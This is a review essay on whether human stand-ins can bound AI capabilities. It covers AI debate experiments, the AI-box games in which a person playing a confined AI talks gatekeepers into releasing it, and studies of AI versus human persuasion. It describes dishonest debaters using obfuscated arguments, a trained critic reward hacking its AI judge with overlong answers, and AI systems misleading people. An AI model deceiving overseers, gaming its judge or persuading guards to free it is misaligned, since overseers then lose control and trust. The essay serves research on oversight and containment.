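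In a prototype debate game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. Both debaters could say anything and draw rectangles, but at the end each could reveal one pixel, the only evidence that couldn't be a lie. The honest player narrowed the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel could settle it, and won most of the informal games. But the judge could also ruin the game by asking both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. The honest player only had to look at the picture, while a human liar might struggle to invent details that fast. An AI might not struggle, so an honest win of this kind wouldn't carry over to debates between stronger AIs.

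Experts in theoretical computer science also held a few debates with a layperson judging. In one, the layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judges could ask questions throughout, and they all picked the honest side.

Irving and Askell worried mainly that a method might look sound when it isn't, because people may lie badly from lack of practice or dislike of lying. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe. This is the same asymmetry between wins and losses, with the liar in the role of the AI player. For the same reason, they wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy was honest. Results from debaters picked at random might suggest that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

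In debate, though, the AI plays both sides by design, so a stronger liar also meets a stronger opponent, and the condition that the opponents stay the same fails. Even if a human liar often beats an honest human, an AI liar may not beat an honest AI as often. The result carries over only if there is some reason to think the honest side's extra ability won't help.

### The argument with a flaw nobody can find

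*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, using expert debaters as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". They debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case.

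The team answered each trick with a new rule. Dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later claim it had meant whatever suited them, so the team introduced cross-examination. The opponent could question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, and the copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. Engineers can copy an AI system but not a person, so one version of the game used teams of two people instead. Using human stand-ins made the method harder to test, because only software could fully provide the honest side's best tool.

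*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a trick that no rule stopped, called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that some step must be wrong. If the honest case is also long, the dishonest debater can say the same about it.

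The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also find the factors, which is extremely hard.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument that looked honest for every question they had been studying. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as they would in an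 honest argument.

The human liars' success is evidence about stronger AI because there is an explanation for it. The honest side loses when it lacks the computing power to search the whole argument, and a cleverer liar can presumably make the argument larger. This gives some reason to expect the same problem when AI systems take both sides, though it doesn't show how often the problem would occur. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be an important limit on debate, and that the alternatives they were considering were better suited to theory or machine-learning experiments than to further experiments with people.

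### Human liars and GPT-4

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also used human debaters as a proxy for powerful future AI, and ran enough sessions to study them quantitatively. Their 19 participants, 12 from New York University's debate team, took part in 413 sessions. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters wrote at most 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

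When the experts were people, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the expert was GPT-4, then a leading AI model, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no clear difference.

The dishonest consultants give the cleanest test of the lower-bound argument, because they face only a judge and no rival debater. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so the human rate was not a lower bound for it. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth. GPT-4 may have deceived judges less often than people did partly because its developers had trained it to be honest. The 40% is therefore a lower bound only for AI systems that lie at least as well as those people did. That condition became more plausible in 2026, when *AI out-persuades expert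 humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI shifted people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did. However, changing someone's view of a policy is a different skill from hiding the evidence in a story.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong, which helps predict how stronger debaters would affect the results. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would have used. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it better. This suggests that as the experts get stronger, judges should become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. However, dishonest debaters would improve too, and the researchers acknowledged that there might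 be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters hadn't found. In that case, the 84% accuracy for debate would be too optimistic. The researchers thought that finding such strategies might only be practical with AI systems that debate well.

### What AI debaters did

AI systems have since taken over the debaters' role, so researchers can compare human stand-ins with AI debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. Among those who talked to a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%,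 a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped human judges and consultancy didn't, as the experiments with human debaters had suggested, but accuracy was far lower, at 57.6% compared with 84%. It would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the debaters, because the tasks differed a great deal. The 2023 debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, while the 2026 judges had no such evidence and often had to overcome a mistaken belief.

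AI liars are not perfect stand-ins either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality. It is unclear whether this will stay true of highly capable AI. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same answer. When such a model fails to lie convincingly, the reason may be that it lacked the skill or willingness, as a student might, and not that the method is strong.

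In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replaced the human judge with a weaker AI and tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, so a judge who copes with human debaters may not cope with better ones.

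The debaters in these experiments followed instructions but had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to win debates. It played both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solution was wrong, with a weaker model as judge. Without the critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up through much more training. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

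This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining itself fully. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them.

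The human debaters could not have found this trick, because the rules in both earlier projects capped the length of every turn. The judge it worked on was also an AI, and a person faced with pages of objections might have stopped reading. But it is the kind of strategy Michael and colleagues had worried about, and it appeared once training pushed a debater hard enough to win.

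## The AI-box experiments

In the AI-box experiments, the person playing the AI has to actually persuade the other player, so a fair win could set a lower bound on how persuasive a stronger AI would be. Much of the dispute over these games is about how fair the wins were.

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list, presented the disagreement behind the games as a short dialogue. A defender of the box proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. A sceptic answers that this might work with an AI less intelligent than people, but a superhuman one would talk its way out. The defender insists they could always say no. The sceptic then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay the defender $10 if the AI is still in the box at the end.

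The sceptic believes that a superhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and no game between two people can establish that. It is easier to test the defender's claim that not even a superhuman AI could persuade someone who has already decided to refuse. If an ordinary person can change the defender's mind, an AI presumably could too. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that the experiment was meant to show that people who make this claim are wrong. His stated policy was to play only against people who recommended the box and could not imagine what would persuade them to open it.

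### The rules and whom they favour

Yudkowsky agreed on only two rules for the first two games: secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game, he wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. He says he had already followed its limits on the AI player but wished he had thought of its limits on the gatekeeper sooner.

| Rule | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time, and the AI cannot lose before then unless its player concedes. | AI player |
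| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, apart from the agreed stake. | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricks and accidental leaks don't count. | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper may refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or none, and may drop out of character. | Gatekeeper |
| The AI player decides the results of any test inside the game, and how the AI came to exist. | AI player |
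| The gatekeeper alone has the authority to release the AI, and may not consult anyone. | AI player |
| The AI player may lie and manipulate without the usual ethical limits on argument. | AI player |
| If the players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper decides. | Gatekeeper |
| Neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree. | Both players, at the public's expense |

The rule that release must be voluntary makes the game harder for the AI player than real life would be. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, a LessWrong user describes obtaining the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, live video from people's phones and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won under the rules, although a real AI with all that would hardly need anyone to let it out.

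The rules on evidence, by contrast, favor the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week and the conversation resumes at once. A real guard could test the cure, sleep on the decision and ask colleagues. The gatekeeper in the hospital game imitated some of this by inventing outlawed tests and absent officials who had to be consulted, and the AI player complained that everything took three times as long.

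None of this helps against a gatekeeper who refuses to care, because someone who answers every argument with "no" for two hours cannot lose. Yudkowsky accepted the imbalance because the experiment wasn't meant to be a game. Both sides should have a fair chance in role-playing, he wrote, but if the AI's side had turned out to be hopeless, that would have been a fair answer to the question. The AI's wins are surprising because the gatekeeper could always refuse, which also means that every win came against somebody who chose to engage.

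Small changes to the rules can make the game much easier or harder for the gatekeeper. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage banned gatekeepers from typing "k" after every message or browsing the web during the game, because he thought both were against the spirit of the experiment. But a person determined to keep an AI confined might sensibly do both, so his version makes the gatekeeper easier to beat. His later game against Alexei had a rule that favored the gatekeeper. Alexei worried that an AI player who controls the backstory could win too easily, for instance by declaring that the AI's builders had taken extraordinary care over safety, so the two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the imagined world. Tuxedage lost and refused to blame the change, though Alexei thought that he himself would have given in under the usual rules.

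### The known games

Yudkowsky won both of his games in 2002. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he disclosed three more games, played for thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

Other people took up the game, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where many people read Yudkowsky's essays. Tuxedage played six games in 2013. pinkgothic (2015) reported a win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* and published the logs. In 2024 datawitch, the gatekeeper whose housemate was the earlier example of how friendship can affect a result, released an AI played by Ra. The most elaborate failure is probably in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, where a user called Double tried to make the conversation unbearably unpleasant and eventually forfeited.

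| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI released |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | AI released |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | AI stayed in |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | AI stayed in |
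| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not reported | AI stayed in |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | AI released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | AI stayed in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | AI stayed in |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not reported | AI released |
| 2013 or later | LessWrong user | Anonymous | Not reported | AI stayed in |
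| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | AI released |
| 2015 or later | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player forfeited |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | AI released |

The stake is what the gatekeeper gave up by releasing the AI. It excludes the fees some gatekeepers paid just to play, such as Alexei's $300.

Tuxedage gives his record as three wins and three losses, but one of those wins came as the gatekeeper, when he talked Fjoelsvider into staying in the box after 80 minutes. As the AI, he won two games out of five.

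The table leaves out a series of games that another player apparently reported to the SL4 list in July 2002. One of Tuxedage's readers, who warned that their memory was extremely fallible, recalled that the gatekeepers seemed to come from outside the community and that all but one released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian woman who considered AI research immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. If this is accurate, it is the AI players' best record by far, but it is weak evidence because it is one reader's recollection of a player's account of their own games.

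Two of the seven AI wins came after the gatekeeper could have claimed victory. pinkgothic's game began at 16:48, and the players understood that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, had been trying to run down the clock but forgot to look at it, and released the AI two minutes after the deadline. In datawitch's summary of the rules, a gatekeeper who holds out for two hours wins automatically, but *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a release well after that. Both results can stand because Yudkowsky's protocol lets a game continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, but they show that some gatekeepers had become too absorbed to claim their win.

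### What the record supports

Yudkowsky won three of his five games. If those five games were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for his true win rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which rules out little except very low and very high rates. A player with a true win rate of 15% would win three or more games out of five only about one time in 40, and a player with a rate of 95% would win three or fewer about as rarely.

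The AI won seven of the 15 games in the table, which gives an interval of 21% to 73% for its win rate. This interval is narrower, but the games mix novices with veterans, strangers with housemates, and at least three sets of rules.

The sample is also unrepresentative. Yudkowsky's protocol page still lists only two of his games, both wins, because he never got around to adding the other three. The table omits SoundLogic's earlier games as gatekeeper, all of which he won. A reader of the hospital game claims to be undefeated as a gatekeeper, and two of datawitch's readers mention wins of their own. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that people had played a great many games and that an AI win was "definitely the exception rather than the norm".

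The protocol includes a good remedy for unreported gatekeeper wins, which is to announce each game and its stake publicly before playing. If everyone did this, those wins would become visible. Ra and datawitch did not announce their game publicly, but datawitch told a few friends beforehand, and the two agreed to publish the result.

On his protocol page, Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. The results barely help in estimating how often people give in. They are more useful against the claim that nobody would ever give in, because a win by the AI player counts against that claim even if losses went unreported.

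### Money on the table

Outsiders found the first results hard to believe partly because the gatekeeper had so little reason to give in. One person on another forum pointed out that there was no AI at the other end and that the gatekeeper would get $10 for refusing. But $10 is a weak incentive, and the AI players did worse when refusing was worth more.

In five of the games in the table, the gatekeeper stood to lose $750 or more by releasing the AI, and the AI won one of them. The AI won five of the seven games with stakes of $40 or less. This could be luck, since a split at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in eight if stakes made no difference. The gatekeepers also differed in other ways, since people who offer thousands of dollars for a conversation are unusual.

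The one win with a lot of money at stake is only a partial exception. Shulman, the gatekeeper, later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win, whether money or status.

Games with little money at stake probably make release too easy, and games with a lot at stake may make it too hard. A real guard would be afraid of causing a catastrophe, and no player feels that fear, however much money is at stake. But a bet also gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI. An AI player might convince the gatekeeper that release would be best for the imagined world. A real guard who believed this would want to open the box, but a gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake would still want to keep it shut.

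The most direct challenge came after datawitch's account appeared in 2024. One reader offered to play gatekeeper against anyone, staking $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, with a trusted forum member as referee. A second reader offered similar terms. At the first reader's stakes, an AI player who wins more than 1 in 11 games, or about 9%, profits on average. At the table's rate of seven wins in 15, the average profit would be more than $4,000 a game. Assuming the table omits no AI wins, it would have to omit about 62 gatekeeper wins for the true rate to be as low as 9%.

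The first reader predicted that nobody would accept. Even if nobody did, that would tell us more about motivated gatekeepers than about gatekeepers in general, since a person who offers such a bet has a strong incentive to keep the AI in the box and has said so in public. People might also decline for ordinary reasons. Ra was not well off, and $1,000 is a lot to risk on one conversation. Volunteers are also scarce because playing the AI is exhausting. Tuxedage disliked it so much that he kept raising his price to deter people, eventually asking $3,000 to play and another $3,000 if he won.

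### Secrecy

In July 2002, a member of the SL4 list asked to see the conversations, and Yudkowsky explained why he kept them secret. He didn't want everyone reading the transcript and deciding that they would not have fallen for it. People have a harder time convincing themselves of that when they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper.

This makes sense as a way to win an argument, but it means outsiders can't check anything. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a user who identified as a scientist pointed out that the AI player and the gatekeeper could be one person with two accounts, or two people who had agreed to pretend. Another user, Arenamontanus, knew some of those involved and considered them sincere, but still wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish the transcripts.

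Even if the games took place as reported, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in, because the exchanges were kept secret. A popular theory is that the AI player stepped out of the role and argued that a win would make people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky, who had the most to gain from denying it, said that he had used no special trick, had not bribed the other player or violated the spirit of the experiment, and had simply done it "the hard way".

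Later players found ways to make the results more credible. Hal Finney, another member of the SL4 list, had suggested in 2002 that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, to show how firmly the gatekeeper meant to refuse. For his game against SoundLogic, Tuxedage let a previous opponent, Leotal, read the logs and confirm that he had broken no rules. He also gave the money to a charity so that nobody could suspect him of handing it back. Alexei did the same check for the first anonymous gatekeeper. These checks make outright fraud unlikely, although the checkers came from the same small circle as the players.

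The best answer to the suspicion is pinkgothic's game, because anyone can read most of it. Part of the log was lost when a computer restarted, and the players reconstructed that part from memory. The AI mainly argued that confinement was cruel to it, an appeal to compassion inside the story. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, said afterwards that he had meant to avoid discussing release but was drawn into it. So at least one gatekeeper gave in without a bribe and without any visible appeal to the cause of AI safety.

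Readers of the log reacted partly as Yudkowsky had predicted. One said a person worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what Tarwedge did. The same reader still found the log a very convincing picture of what would happen with a real boxed AI, since somebody would eventually let it out. Another still could not believe the result but accepted that it was genuine, which they had not done for any of the secret games. Publication seems to have persuaded people more than secrecy did. pinkgothic had assumed Yudkowsky would object to publishing the log, but learned from him by email that he did not.

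One reason to keep the logs secret is that players say things they would not want strangers to read. Datawitch thought that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. An AI player who expects an audience may hold back, and a gatekeeper may worry about their reputation. As a compromise, a reader of datawitch's account proposed that a trusted third party read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety.

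### Who guarded the box

Nearly all the known gatekeepers came from communities that think a lot about dangerous AI. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Someone who believes that a superhuman AI could destroy the world ought to guard it more carefully than most people would. But some critics on LessWrong suspected that its members are unusually easy to persuade, because they pride themselves on following an argument to its conclusion and will consider any scenario an opponent describes. A guard who finds the conversation silly may be safer. If the SL4 series happened as the reader remembered it, though, people outside the community gave in too.

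Several gatekeepers also knew the AI player. Tarwedge and pinkgothic had role-played together for years, and pinkgothic relied on some of the trust this had built during the game. Tuxedage refuses on principle to play against friends, partly because they find it harder to resist, but he made an exception for Alexei, whom he knew slightly. He misjudged Alexei's personality and lost, and he concluded that knowing each other had helped both players.

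SoundLogic was a stranger, so Tuxedage spent time finding out how he reasoned and what he believed about AI, and estimated that a high proportion of the arguments were tailored to SoundLogic. How much the win shows about a confined AI depends partly on whether its builders let it read enough to do the same research. A system with no information about its guard would have to learn everything from the conversation, as pinkgothic's AI mostly did. pinkgothic had prepared some personal information about Tarwedge but never used it.

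An outside reviewer of that game saw a subtler problem in its backstory. Before starting, the players had agreed that competent people had built the AI and trusted the gatekeeper's judgement. The reviewer thought this invited Tarwedge to trust the AI's design, and she counted it against the game, though she still judged the result a win. Backstory caused more trouble in another LessWrong game, in which the players bet forum reputation points. The AI stayed in the box, but the gatekeeper's decision depended on facts about the AI's creation that nobody had settled, so the players halved the bet.

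### "Nothing could persuade me"

Yudkowsky set out to refute the narrow claim that no possible message could persuade a person who had resolved to refuse. Most of the later games didn't test this claim, because most of the gatekeepers didn't believe it. The people who offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars seemed merely curious to him. Before he played, Alexei gave a superhuman AI a 99% chance of beating him, and datawitch was already certain that one could get out. Of the gatekeepers in the table, only Russell and McFadzean clearly believed the claim, and both released the AI.

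Two cases are enough to refute the claim for Russell and McFadzean. For everyone else, the games are a warning about how people become so confident. They try to think of an argument that would persuade them, fail, and infer that none exists. *Shut up and do the impossible!* argues that this shows only that they haven't found one yet. Alexei, who won his game, likewise concluded that his failure to imagine a persuasive argument was a terrible way to estimate how persuadable he was.

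Gatekeepers who answered questions before and after playing nearly always became less confident, including those who had won:

- SoundLogic, who lost, first gave an AI built only to answer questions a 30% chance of persuading him. Afterwards he put it at 99% or more.
- Tarwedge, who lost, went from 25% to 90%.
- The first anonymous gatekeeper, who won, went from 50% to more than 80%.

These answers show that the experience was impressive, but they are weaker evidence about AI because the gatekeepers had only met a person. Tuxedage wondered whether players who had paid to play him, and then lost sleep over the game or narrowly beat him, were praising his skill to justify the expense. His forecasts were also poor. He gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, but lost both games, while pinkgothic expected to lose and won.

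SoundLogic later stopped endorsing his decision to release the AI. He described what had happened as something like a temporary phase that Tuxedage had induced. The win is less impressive as an argument because SoundLogic rejected it after a few days' thought, but it is just as serious a security failure, since a real guard who opened the box during such a phase could not undo the release.

Defenders of the experiment also point to how much the people playing the AI lacked. Besides the handicaps that datawitch raised with critics, such as the two-hour limit, they ran short of time to type. Tuxedage prepared 30 to 40 lines of argument for SoundLogic and expected to use seven or eight at most. The rules set no ethical limits on him, but he set some for himself and held back the tactic he found most disturbing until he no longer needed it. An AI without such scruples would have used it sooner.

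A real AI would also get more than one conversation, so a guard who wins nearly every game might still release it eventually. datawitch asked readers to imagine guarding the box as a full-time job, with an eight-hour shift every day. If, for illustration, each day carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of getting through 250 working days would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The days would not really be independent, since a guard might grow more stubborn with practice or more worn down.

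By 2024 the original proposal had lost much of its practical interest. As datawitch remarked, companies had given their AI systems internet access within months of launch. One reader replied that the question survives in a different form, because staff still read what a model writes and decide whether it is safe to release, and many of them probably think nobody could talk them into a wrong decision.

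### One person with the key

Prisons look like a strong counterexample, because clever prisoners talk to guards every day and guards very rarely let them go. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* uses Yudkowsky himself as an example. He can apparently talk his way out of an imaginary box about half the time, but it seems very unlikely that he could persuade a prison guard to free him in a few hours. The essay cites this difference as a reason to distrust the experiments.

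Much of the difference lies in the arrangements around the guard. Arenamontanus, who passed on a colleague's version of the same objection, noted that a prisoner has to defeat a system. A guard who wants to help must get the prisoner past other guards and faces punishment afterwards. Another user added that prison psychologists talk to inmates at length but aren't given the keys. The protocol removes these obstacles by giving one person sole authority and forbidding consultation. Prisoners also have much less to offer than an AI that might cure diseases, so their failures don't show that a guard would refuse the AI.

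The comparison therefore casts more doubt on the box that Yudkowsky tested than on his results. Someone who wanted to confine an AI could separate the people who talk to it from the people who can release it, and require several people to agree to any release. These measures might not contain a superhuman AI, which could try to turn the guards against one another, but they would remove the weakness that the games exploited. Yudkowsky's list of possible variants includes a committee of gatekeepers, all of whom the AI must convince. He recommended allowing much more time for this variant and said he would not take part in it.

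## How human persuaders compare with AI systems

In the AI-box games a person did the persuading, and the lower-bound argument assumes that an AI would persuade at least as well. Researchers have since compared people and AI systems on the same persuasion tasks, and the AI systems did better in most of the recent comparisons.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes an early test in which models gave quiz-takers misleading advice. The models' advice lowered accuracy by 10%, while misleading advice from people lowered it by 20%. GPT-4 also did badly as a dishonest consultant in the debate experiments, so a person who played a deceptive AI in those years may have been a better liar than any system that existed.

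### Debates with strangers

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

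When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than when two people debated without them. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. It means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.81 divided by 2.81). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters who received the facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

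The experiment doesn't establish that personal information gave GPT-4 its lead, although for over a year it looked like good evidence of this. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error, which changes the p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information from 0.04 to 0.07. After the correction, GPT-4's lead was also no longer statistically clear on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

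The human opponents in these debates were not very strong, since they were ordinary participants with no reward for winning. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave both sides a financial reason to try. They offered 888 people money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz and paid 354 others to influence them. Each quiz-taker worked alone, chatted with a human persuader, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

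Quiz-takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was widest when the persuader was lying. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer reduced this to 62.4%, and Claude reduced it to 55.1%, a drop about twice as large.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank from about 13 points at the start to around four by the tenth question, a loss of about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz-takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less willing to follow it afterwards, but this did not happen with human persuaders.

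The result also depended on the model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, it was not clearly more persuasive than people overall, although it misled quiz takers more often. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes much of the disagreement among earlier comparisons to differences in context.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

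The largest study of what makes an AI persuasive had no human persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They measured agreement on a 0–100 scale and compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who hadn't.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that researchers had developed for human conversations, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The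 difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training was more than twice as large.

The persuasive models all made many factual claims. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiments. Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They thought AI could exceed even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly.

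### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg's group tested that prediction in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares several frontier models with five groups of human persuaders. In the table, "shift" means the change in opinion in percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

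| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Four rounds against 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and spent about 8 paid hours on research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
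| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice and thousands of earlier conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts competed for a £1,000 prize for the best persuader in each group, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The debaters included four world champions. In the coaching sessions, they could read their old transcripts, see how far each conversation had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages grew longer and contained more facts, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, nobody's was above the AI's average.

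Debaters normally took 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers held the AI to human length and made it wait about as long as a debater would. This erased its lead, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Human experts therefore seem to be weaker mainly because they are slow, not because they lack persuasive techniques that the AI has.

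Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results definitive. They nearly are for typed conversations between strangers about policy, since AI's lead held on all ten issues and in almost every subgroup of listeners. But people usually play crisis games face to face, often with colleagues, and the researchers warn that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. In some games, the human stand-in may be more persuasive than a current AI would be.

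### Which advantages a player could imitate

In a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater about 280. At the debaters' pace, writing 1,900 words would take nearly an hour, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A player in a typed game could narrow this gap by pasting in prepared arguments, though the researchers had disabled pasting for everyone in their study. At a common speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a player could say 1,900 words in about 13 minutes, but few people would sit through it. The player would also need to have the facts ready, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

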